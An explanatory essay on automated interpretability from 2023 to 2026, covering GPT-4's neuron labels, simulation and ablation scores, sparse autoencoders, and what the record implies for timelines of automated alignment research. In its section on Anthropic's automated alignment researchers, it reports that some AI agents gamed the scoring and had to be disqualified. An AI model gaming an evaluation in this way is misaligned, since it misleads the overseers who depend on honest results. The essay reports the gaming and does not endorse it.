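# Progress of automated interpretability from 2023 to 2026 as evidence about automation timelines

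## What automated interpretability is, and what would count as automated alignment research

Automated interpretability means using one AI model to explain what the internal parts of another do. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Researchers in that field had mostly inspected the parts by hand. It is also a small part of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers were already using AI to describe parts of image models in 2022. Since 2023 they have also published scores for the explanations that language models write about other language models. Because of this record, automated interpretability comes up in arguments about when AI will carry out alignment research itself.

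### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises in turn. One part of each layer moves information between tokens. The other part, called the MLP, contains the neurons. For each token, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs a single number, called its activation. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons in 48 layers. Nobody designs what each neuron does. Its function results from training, which adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well.

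A label can describe what activates a neuron without explaining what the neuron does. Suppose a neuron activates strongly on every full stop and barely at all elsewhere. The obvious label is "full stops", but OpenAI pointed out when it announced its 2023 work that such a neuron could be signalling that the next word should start with a capital letter, or counting sentences. Nobody could tell these possibilities apart on ordinary prose. Researchers could test them on text chosen for the purpose, such as "approx. five", where the full stop doesn't end a sentence. They could also force the neuron's activation to zero and check whether the model becomes less likely to capitalise the next word.

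In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike, who co-led alignment work at OpenAI, gave a similar example, a neuron that activates on text about Canada. To get beyond this correlation, he said, one would have to write new text about Canada, then text about things that only resemble it, and then edit passages to see whether the neuron stops activating.

Many neurons are even harder to name because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the concepts overlap. This can work if most concepts are absent from most text, because two overlapping concepts will then rarely be active together. If this explanation is right, individual neurons are the wrong units to name.

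A *feature* is the proposed replacement, a direction in the model's activations (that is, a weighted pattern across many neurons) that is meant to stand for one concept. Researchers look for features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, small network that they train on the first network's activations. If x is the list of activations at one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ,

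where each dᵢ is a feature's direction and each zᵢ is how active that feature is. The number of features n is usually much larger than the length of x, and training pushes almost all of the zᵢ to zero for any given token. Whether the result finds the network's own units is an open question. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that the field still has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, and that the features an autoencoder finds depend on the text used to train it. Autoencoders trained on general web-style text, for instance, tend to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts have one.

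A *circuit* is a set of connected components (neurons, features or larger blocks) that together carry out one behaviour. Researchers typically find circuits by intervention. They copy activations from the model's run on one input into its run on another and see which copies change the output.

The remaining terms describe the AI doing the explaining. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure in which an explainer and a simulator are used to study a third model, the *subject model*. The *explainer* receives a stretch of text with a neuron's activations and writes a short account of what the neuron fires on (summarised in Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). Each line of its input has one token, a tab and the activation as a number. The *simulator* then uses only that account to predict the neuron's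 activation on each token of a text. The explanation scores higher the more closely these predictions match the real activations. An *interpretability agent* is a language model that chooses an experiment on the subject model, runs it and uses the result to decide what to try next.

### OpenAI's stated purpose

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described three pillars: training AI with human feedback, training AI to help people evaluate other AI, and training AI to do alignment research. OpenAI hoped the third would let it hand almost all of the mental labour of alignment research to AI. It also acknowledged that the plan gave too little weight to interpretability, in which it had invested too little.

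Nine months later the neuron study appeared, and OpenAI placed it under the third pillar. OpenAI acknowledged that most of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly, but argued that the method "scales with the pace of AI development", so better models should write better explanations. The announcement also said that OpenAI wanted models eventually to form, test and iterate on "fully general hypotheses", as an interpretability researcher would. Together, these statements amount to a loose prediction that later results can support or contradict.

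In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use it to align far more capable systems, all within four years. Automated interpretability was an example of the work this AI would take over. It was also one of the checks on whether to trust the AI, because it would search the AI's internals for signs of trouble. Bad explanations would therefore weaken both the research and the check. Leike told Filan that his team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research tasks and found it "just not very useful".

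Automated interpretability is useful to forecasters because it is research on neural networks with several years of results, whereas most other evidence is about programming. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, observe that existing benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as generating ideas and deciding which to pursue. Interpretability fills some of that gap, but it has its own selection problem, because researchers automated neuron labelling early partly because a program could score it. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) calls the general mistake of extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure "streetlighting", and recommends starting from a list of the tasks that make up the job.

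### The six steps of a research project

Empirical research involves choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing a test, running it, reading the result and judging what it establishes. The example of the full-stop neuron shows what each step means in practice, and who or what performed it when GPT-4 labelled neurons in 2023.

| Step | The full-stop neuron | In the 2023 labelling procedure |
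|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Is this neuron, or any single neuron, worth explaining? | Researchers, once for all neurons |
| Forming a hypothesis | "It activates on full stops" | The explainer |
| Designing a test | Predict its activations from the label, or switch it off | Researchers, once for all neurons |
| Running the test | Collect predicted and real activations | The simulator and ordinary code |
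| Reading the result | How closely do the two agree? | A formula |
| Judging what it establishes | Does it detect full stops, prepare capitals or count sentences? | Researchers, for the method as a whole |

The task "label this neuron" therefore consists of forming a hypothesis, which takes some thought, and running a test that people had designed. Reading the result only requires computing a number. OpenAI also tried a variant in which GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and then revised its explanation based on the neuron's activations on them, which involves a little test design. The basic procedure is at level 1 on the 0-to-5 scale of scientific autonomy in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026). At level 1, the system performs one bounded task, while people define it, supply the inputs and interpret the output. At level 3, the system selects its own experiments and updates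 a model from the results, within a question that people have fixed.

Other authors divide the process differently. Chan and colleagues use four stages: ideas and priorities, designing experiments, running them, and analysing results. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) uses six, but two of them are scientific writing and paper generation. None of the six is a separate stage for deciding whether the finding holds.

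That last step is listed separately because a label can look right and still establish very little. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested two claims implied by each of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons. The first was that the neuron activates on all text that fits the label and on no other text. The second, tested by intervening, was that the neuron carries that concept in the model's computation. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates on the first claim, and the interventions showed little or no causal effect.

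Automation elsewhere in the field has been just as patchy. Automated Circuit Discovery finds which components matter for a task, but a person has to define the task beforehand and work out afterwards what the components do. Sharkey and colleagues write that even if AI carried out the existing circuit-finding procedures from start to finish, the explanations would not be satisfactory, because the procedures themselves are not good enough yet. This caution applies to every row of the table. AI is kept from producing good explanations partly by missing science, which a person with unlimited time would also lack.

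### Three meanings of "substantial"

The claim that AI will soon do a substantial share of alignment research can mean at least three different things, and each needs its own test.

The least demanding definition is that AI accounts for most of the hours spent on well-specified tasks, such as writing an experiment, running it and plotting the output. Leike described automation to Filan in roughly this way, as handing over one type of task after another, but he wanted 99 or 99.9 per cent of tasks automated. The threshold matters because the work left to people limits the speedup. If people must still do a share h of the work, and the rest takes none of their time, each person's output can rise by a factor of at most 1/h. Automating 60 per cent of the work therefore multiplies output by at most 2.5, and automating 99 per cent by at most 100. AI could do most of the work while the pace of research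 increases only modestly.

It also matters whose hours are counted. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for a combined 800 hours on how to train a strong model using only a weaker one as its teacher. They recovered 97 per cent of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had recovered 23 per cent in seven days. The agents cost about $22 an hour, so in any large run AI would log more hours than people. A more useful figure is AI's share of the work, measured in the hours people would have needed to do it. That is closer to what Chan and colleagues want to measure when they propose tracking how researchers at AI companies spend their time.

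In a stronger sense, automated alignment research means AI completing whole projects that experts accept without redoing them. The Anthropic result falls short of this. Some agents gamed the scoring, and people had to find and disqualify those entries. The best method gave no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training setup. Anthropic had picked the problem because it has a single objective score, and said the result does not mean current models are general-purpose alignment scientists.

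How soon experts accept an AI's research depends on how hard the research is to check. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, thinks this depends on the kind of research. He considers tasks with a numerical score to improve the easiest to judge. Empirical work that resembles normal science is harder, though people have a decent record of evaluating it. Conceptual work is the hardest, because the main way to check it is to think about it, and people who think about alignment often disagree. Interpretability is mostly empirical by this division, but the questions of what a feature is and what would count as explaining one look conceptual. Experts might well accept an AI's circuit analysis years before they accept its answers to those questions.

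In the most demanding sense, automated alignment research means that AI sets the agenda, deciding which problems matter and which to drop. This goes further than choosing a method. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that agents starting from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents choosing their own direction, but people had already picked the ten failures to work on and the benchmarks that defined success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. Setting the agenda is also different from what Carlsmith calls "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the research is safe or good. An AI could direct a programme long before anyone agreed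 to that.

These three need not arrive in order. An AI might suggest excellent next projects while its finished work still needs checking line by line. Leike's example of a small, useful task was to show a model a new paper and ask what to do next. King likewise separates autonomy from quality, noting that a level 5 system, which is free to find its own problems, may still produce trivial or incorrect work.

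Each of these milestones therefore needs its own forecast. The blog Planned Obsolescence estimates that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median time until it arrives. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) mentions a survey of AI academics whose median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The model itself forecasts separate dates for AI that replaces a project's whole coding staff and AI that matches the best human researcher's judgement about what to investigate. The gap between those dates depends on how good the AI's judgement is when coding is automated, how fast that judgement improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research.

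## 2023: GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

On 9 May 2023 OpenAI released a short written description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with a score for each description. GPT-4 wrote all 307,200 descriptions and made the predictions used to score them. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen et al., 2023) notes that many earlier methods for language models either needed people or could detect only simple patterns such as single tokens.

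### From text to a score

Bills and colleagues first ran tens of thousands of 64-token text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they kept the excerpts with the highest activations, because GPT-4 wrote better descriptions from these than from random text. Accounts of the numbers differ. Lee and colleagues report 60,000 excerpts, with the top five given to GPT-4, while Atkinson and Feucht report 50,000 and the top 20.

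According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a program then set negative activations to zero, scaled the rest to between 0 and 10, and rounded them to whole numbers. GPT-4 received a prompt containing a few worked examples, followed by the neuron's excerpts with the resulting number beside each token, and completed it with a short description of the neuron. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces one example, in which GPT-4 described neuron 131 in layer 5 as activating on citations.

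GPT-4 then acted as the simulator. It received the description and excerpts it had not seen, without any activations. For each token, it gave a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation was the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. For example, if it gave 0 a probability of 0.7 and 10 a probability of 0.3, the prediction would be 3.

The final step compared predictions with reality on ten excerpts, five on which the neuron activates strongly and five random ones. Most neurons are silent on most text, so random excerpts alone would contain too few activations to measure anything. Let aᵢ be the neuron's real activation on token i and sᵢ the simulated one, with ā and s̄ their averages over all the tokens in the ten excerpts. The simulation score is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading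 Them*, writes out from OpenAI's released code:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² ]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged, so the simulator has to match the pattern of the activations but not their overall level.

This example shows the arithmetic with a made-up neuron and a five-token sentence. The neuron activates strongly on "Monday" and weakly on the "on" before it. The table gives the predictions a simulator might make from two different descriptions of the neuron.

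| | See | you | on | Monday | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Predicted from "making plans to meet" | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Each row has an average of 2. Subtracting it gives −2, −2, 1, 5, −2 for the real activations and −2, −2, −2, 8, −2 for the first set of predictions. The products of each pair add up to 4 + 4 − 2 + 40 + 4 = 50. The squares sum to 38 and 80, so the score for "days of the week" is 50 / √(38 × 80) ≈ 0.91. The same steps for "making plans to meet" give 15 / √(38 × 30) ≈ 0.44. The broader description loses more than half the score because of one false positive, on "See". The narrower one gets 0.91 despite missing the activation on "on", because the large activation on "Monday" contributes most of the sum. A real score is calculated the same way over about 640 tokens.

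A high correlation doesn't establish that the description captures anything GPT-2 uses. Bills and colleagues therefore defined a second measure, the ablation score, which Atkinson and Feucht set out as

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average).

D(simulated) is how much GPT-2's next-token probabilities change when researchers overwrite the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions. D(average) is how much they change when researchers use the neuron's average activation instead. If D(simulated) is 0.02 and D(average) is 0.05, the ablation score is 0.6. This measure took too much compute to run on every neuron. Bills and colleagues found that the correlation was a reasonable substitute and mostly used that. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, because GPT-4 might have been writing descriptions that only GPT-4 could use.

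### Most of the descriptions were poor

OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with descriptions scoring at least 0.8, about 0.3 per cent of the total. Stanford researchers later counted about 1,700, or 0.6 per cent. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The average score was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and was lower in deeper layers. Chen obtained a similar average, 0.160, on a sample of 400 of the released neurons. On that sample, a rule that ignores the descriptions scores higher than GPT-4. The score is a correlation, so its square is the share of the variation in a neuron's activations that the predictions can account for. That share is about 2 per cent at the average score and 64 per cent at a score of 0.8.

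Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers. OpenAI said that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and that it had also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 failed to explain well. One of OpenAI's baselines was a lookup table of a neuron's average activation for each token. Comparing neurons with such baselines helped its researchers find ones with more complicated behaviour, such as neurons that respond to similes.

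Bills and colleagues also had contractors write explanations. OpenAI's announcement gives only the ranking, with GPT-4 below the humans, but *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports that both sets of explanations scored low. The gap between 0.15 and 1 is therefore hard to treat as a measure of what GPT-4 lacked. A low score can mean that the explainer wrote a bad description, that the simulator misapplied a good one, or that no short description of the neuron exists. The simulator was certainly part of the problem, since Atkinson and Feucht note that it had not reached human performance at predicting activations.

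Another experiment suggests that the neurons themselves were a larger part of the reason for the low scores. Bills and colleagues looked for directions in layer 10 that GPT-4 could explain better than single neurons. They started with a random direction and had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations. They then held the simulated activations fixed, adjusted the direction so that its real activations matched them more closely, and had GPT-4 describe the new direction. After they repeated these steps, the average score was 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons in the same layer.

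The explaining and scoring steps were the same in both cases, so the gain came from changing what GPT-4 had to explain. Part of the gain is circular, because the procedure searches for directions that suit GPT-4's descriptions whether or not GPT-2 uses them. Still, the 2023 average is a poor measure of GPT-4's research ability, since choosing a different unit to explain raised the score nearly fivefold without any improvement in GPT-4.

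The results also got much worse as the subject model grew, which OpenAI suggested might be because later layers are harder to explain. This decline is a problem for the argument that the method will improve along with AI, since the models that most need explaining are growing too. The 2023 experiment also had an advantage that anyone checking a frontier model for problems would lack: an explainer far larger than its subject. Atkinson and Feucht cite an estimate of 1.75 trillion parameters for GPT-4, which would make it over 1,000 times larger than GPT-2 XL, with its 1.5 billion.

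### What raised the scores

OpenAI listed three changes that improved the scores, and they have different implications for automation. One was to train the subject model with a different activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's weighted sum of inputs into its output. Bills and colleagues found that models trained with certain other functions had neurons that were easier to explain. For example, they tried a sparse function, which is meant to leave fewer neurons active at once. Changing the activation function made the task easier but didn't make GPT-4 any better at it.

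Another way to improve the descriptions was to have GPT-4 come up with counterexamples to them and revise them in response. The model was the same as before, but it could now get evidence beyond the excerpts people had selected for it. The improvement was an early sign that the descriptions had been limited partly by how little the explainer was allowed to do.

The remaining change was to use a more capable explainer. The average score rose with the explainer's capability, although Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. This was the first evidence that language models get better at explaining neurons as they get better in general, without anyone training them specifically for it, and the first support for OpenAI's prediction that future models would find better explanations.

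An independent comparison from October 2023 makes that evidence look weaker. Lee and colleagues ran OpenAI's code with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as explainers, and also tried simpler ways of presenting the text. OpenAI's original prompt put a number after every token, which made it about four times as long as the text alone and hard for a person to follow. The "Summary" prompt from Lee and colleagues showed the plain text followed by a list of the tokens with the highest activations, without the numbers, and used an average of 959 tokens per neuron instead of 2,338.

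| Measure | GPT-3.5, original prompt | GPT-4, original prompt | GPT-3.5, Summary prompt | GPT-4, Summary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation score, random neurons | 0.096 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.124 |
| Simulation score, neurons OpenAI had scored above 0.35 | 0.242 | 0.228 | 0.293 | 0.225 |
| Similarity to the known answer, 19 puzzles | 0.842 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.866 |
| Human rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 4.37 | 4.31 | 4.40 |

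On random neurons with the original prompt, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the explainer raised the average score by 0.025. Simplifying the prompt raised GPT-3.5's score by slightly more and closed the gap. On neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35, GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 with either prompt. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues had to use a GPT-3.5 model as the simulator, because OpenAI did not give outside users GPT-4's token probabilities. That simulator may have been unable to use whatever GPT-4's descriptions added. The two explainers also explained different random samples of neurons.

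The other two measures, puzzles and human ratings, don't depend on a simulator. The puzzles are artificial activation patterns that Bills and colleagues wrote by hand, each with a known correct explanation. Lee and colleagues measured how close each answer was in meaning to that explanation, and GPT-4 scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 with every prompt they tried. For the human ratings, five of the paper's authors rated descriptions without knowing which prompt had produced them. They rated GPT-4's descriptions far higher than GPT-3.5's with the original prompt, but only slightly higher with the Summary prompt. However, they were comparing prompts and did not judge the two models side by side.

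The figures suggest that stronger models did write better descriptions in 2023, but that much of their advantage came from coping better with an awkward prompt. A forecaster who drew a trend line through only the original-prompt scores would credit general capability with a gain that a quick rewrite of the prompt could also have produced.

### The limits that OpenAI conceded

OpenAI listed the procedure's limitations in the release. GPT-4 had to write short descriptions, but a neuron might be polysemantic, or might respond to a single concept that people have no word for. The procedure did not explain how an activation affects the model's output, as in the full-stop example, or what mechanism produces the activation. OpenAI therefore warned that even a high-scoring description described only a correlation and could fail badly on text unlike the excerpts used to test it. The procedure also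 needed a lot of computing power, because GPT-4 had to predict an activation for every token of every test excerpt.

OpenAI's longer-term goal was to find and explain whole circuits automatically, and to use the results to detect safety problems in its largest models before and after deployment. It said there was "a long way to go" before these techniques could reveal behaviour such as dishonesty. That assessment is fair, because a label for one neuron is a hypothesis about one small part of a model, and a safety case would need many such hypotheses to be correct and to fit together.

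### Testing the best descriptions

Four months later, Jing Huang and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, measured how serious some of these limitations were. For *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, they randomly sampled 300 neurons from the most favourable cases, the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8.

They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence around each one, then ran the sentences through GPT-2 XL to find any that did not activate the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted the description, to find activations that the description fails to cover. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found over 95 per cent valid, and removed the rest.

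The results come as two proportions:

- precision = fitting texts that activate the neuron / all fitting texts
- recall = fitting texts that activate the neuron / all texts that activate it

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. On average, a neuron did not activate on 36 per cent of the text that matched its description, and half of the text that did activate it did not match the description. The F1 score, which combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's descriptions did contain information about the neurons.

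This test is stricter than OpenAI's own claim. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI had said only that a score of 0.8 means the description accounts for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". A description could therefore be right about the strong activations and still do badly on this test. But the stricter test is often the relevant one for someone who wants to use the label. For example, a safety researcher who relies on a neuron labelled "threats" needs to know how often it fails to activate on a threat.

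The F1 scores were also almost unrelated to GPT-4's simulation scores, with a correlation of −0.1, so a higher simulation score was no help in choosing among the top-scoring descriptions. The simulation score may still be useful across its whole range, because all 300 descriptions had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow can hide a strong relationship.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can get an excellent score. Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as activating on "2000 and 2001" when it activates only on "2000". The description is half wrong, so its precision is 0.5. The simulation score will reveal the mistake only if the test text contains "2001". The five strongly activating excerpts are unlikely to contain it, since the neuron doesn't activate on it. If a share p of all text excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random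 excerpts does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p for small p. If p is one in a thousand, the test would miss the error about 99.5 per cent of the time. Testing the neuron on a sentence written to include "2001" would expose the error.

GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to days of the week. Huang and colleagues found that it also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and that the weekdays it missed had no "on" before them. A person who noticed the first few exceptions would probably have guessed that the preposition mattered and tried some new sentences, but the basic 2023 procedure gave GPT-4 no way to test new sentences. Of 100 neurons whose descriptions had gaps in coverage, at least six also responded to the opposite of the stated concept, such as "above" for a neuron described as responding to "below". In most cases, however, the extra activations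 formed a coherent concept unrelated to the description, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons, and rewording the description could not have combined the two into a single concept.

For the causal test, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", which it completes with 2024. They recorded the activations of chosen neurons on "The year after 2000 is" and inserted those activations while the model processed the first prompt. If those neurons encode the year, the answer should change to 2001.

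They built two such tasks, each with 256 pairs of prompts, for each of six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations. The six concepts together covered about 27 per cent of all GPT-4's descriptions. For each concept, they used GPT-4's scores to rank the neurons in the layers they tested, swapped the activations of the top-ranked ones, and counted how often the output changed as expected. They repeated this for neurons picked at random and for neurons picked by a simple measure of how closely their activations followed the relevant words in the test prompts.

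Except for numbers, the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions picked out had about as much effect as random ones. Even for numbers, the neurons picked out by the simple statistic had much more effect. The statistic had an advantage because it came from the test prompts themselves, but its success shows that there were influential neurons to find. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons that it ranked highest accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. For editing how GPT-2 handles verbs or locations, GPT-4's labels would have been no better than choosing neurons at random.

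Single neurons were a poor target for explanation in any case. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way, and the relevant sets contained hundreds of neurons. Their first experiment had also suggested that information about a concept was spread so widely that the choice of neurons hardly mattered. A simple classifier trained on 16 neurons with similar descriptions reached an F1 score of 0.73, while one trained on 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69.

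They also questioned whether ordinary English is precise enough to describe neurons. Over 30 per cent of GPT-4's descriptions contained "related to". The description "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover toppings, all Italian food or both, so there is no way to decide whether an activation on "basil" counts for or against it. Huang and colleagues suggested using a programming language instead, which would give each explanation one definite meaning. Atkinson and Feucht concluded more broadly that the hard parts of interpretability are mainly conceptual, because researchers don't know which units to interpret or what form an interpretation should take.

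Much of the field responded by studying learned features instead of neurons. In late 2026, however, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Cammarata and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues) argued that neurons in newer models can be explained.

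## 2023 to 2024: labelling millions of learned features

By late 2023, there was good reason to think that a better explainer would not solve the problem of labelling neurons. Anthropic had trained a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, a mix too varied for any short label to cover.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, first tried to train models without polysemantic neurons. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Each text contains one of four equally common concepts, A, B, C or D, and each concept is followed by a different token. The training loss is the average of −ln p, where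 p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron activates only on A, the model predicts the next token correctly after A and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for a loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron activates on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes two concepts.

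Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model as it was and looked for better units inside it afterwards, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

With the same symbols as before (x for the activations at one token, zᵢ for how active feature i is and dᵢ for its direction), the autoencoder computes each zᵢ and then rebuilds x:

zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

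x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here wᵢ is a set of weights that detects feature i, cᵢ shifts the level at which the feature becomes active, b is a fixed offset and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights, directions and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on feature activity. The researchers choose λ to set how much reconstruction accuracy they will give up for fewer active features.

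The penalty is needed because there are more features than neurons, so the same activations can be rebuilt in infinitely many ways. Take a model with two neurons and three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) equal both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃. The penalty is 7λ for the first reconstruction and 5λ for the second, so training favours the second, which has a single active feature. (The directions all have length 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ.) A person or an explainer then has one feature to label at that token instead of two. In a real autoencoder, the difference is between a few dozen or a few hundred active features and many thousands.

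The autoencoder's loss doesn't measure whether features are meaningful, so nothing guarantees that they will make sense to people. The loss doesn't include the model's output either, so researchers can use a feature's effect on the output as an independent check. If a feature that activates on Arabic text also makes the model more likely to write Arabic characters, the match cannot be a result of the autoencoder's training.

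One of Anthropic's features responded mainly to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. The closest neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

### Features against neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. When they replaced the layer's real activations with this autoencoder's reconstructions, the layer kept 79 per cent of its contribution to the model's predictions.

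To test whether the typical feature was easier to understand than the typical neuron, one of the paper's authors scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The team started with a human evaluation because they trusted no metric more than human judgement. The scorer interpreted each feature or neuron and gave it up to 14 points: 3 for his confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well it fitted the strongly activating tokens, 3 for how well it fitted the effects on the model's next-token predictions, and 3 for how specific it was. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, since many polysemantic neurons look coherent when only their strongest activations are examined. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not even form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12.

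This was slow, so Anthropic also had Claude 2 label the units and predict their activations, using a variant of OpenAI's 2023 procedure. Anthropic gave Claude 49 short examples for each unit, including strong activations, weaker ones, random text, and ten cases in which the tokens that most strongly activated the unit appeared in other contexts. Claude then predicted activations on 60 new examples of nine tokens each. The wider range of examples made this a harder test than OpenAI's. A feature's activation is zero on almost all random text, so a test made of top excerpts and random ones mainly measures whether the simulator can distinguish a large activation from zero.

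Claude's predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. In a separate test, Claude used only the label of a feature or neuron to judge whether it makes a given token more likely to come next. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This test is more informative because Claude had written the labels mainly from the text that activates each feature or neuron.

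As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. The scrambled model's features got a higher median score than the real model's when Claude predicted their activations. Many of the scrambled model's features responded only to one particular token, which makes them trivial to label and predict. The human rubric scored the real model higher, partly because it gives points for sensible effects on the output. Simpler units are therefore one of several things that can raise an automated score without any improvement in the explanations.

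### From thousands of features to millions

In 2023, it was unclear whether any of this would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders of increasing size on activations from halfway through the layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model.

| Features in the dictionary | Share that never activated on 10 million tokens | Features left | Features for San Francisco |
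|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

The last column shows feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. This makes it hard to say how many features Claude has, and any count of labelled features depends on the chosen dictionary size.

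Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working features. The reconstructions from all three dictionaries captured at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, but the rest belonged to no feature and so could not be labelled.

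Templeton and colleagues checked labels in several ways, each on a small number of features. They chose four features with clear meanings, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activating texts per feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Nearly all the texts with strong activations fitted the label, while those with weak activations fitted it less well. Opus also wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons and used them to predict activations. Its predictions were significantly better for the features than for the neurons.

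The rating scale measures whether the concept is present when the feature is active, but not whether the feature is active when the concept is present. Huang and colleagues had tested both for GPT-4's neuron labels. Templeton and colleagues said the second was harder to quantify because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature activated on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

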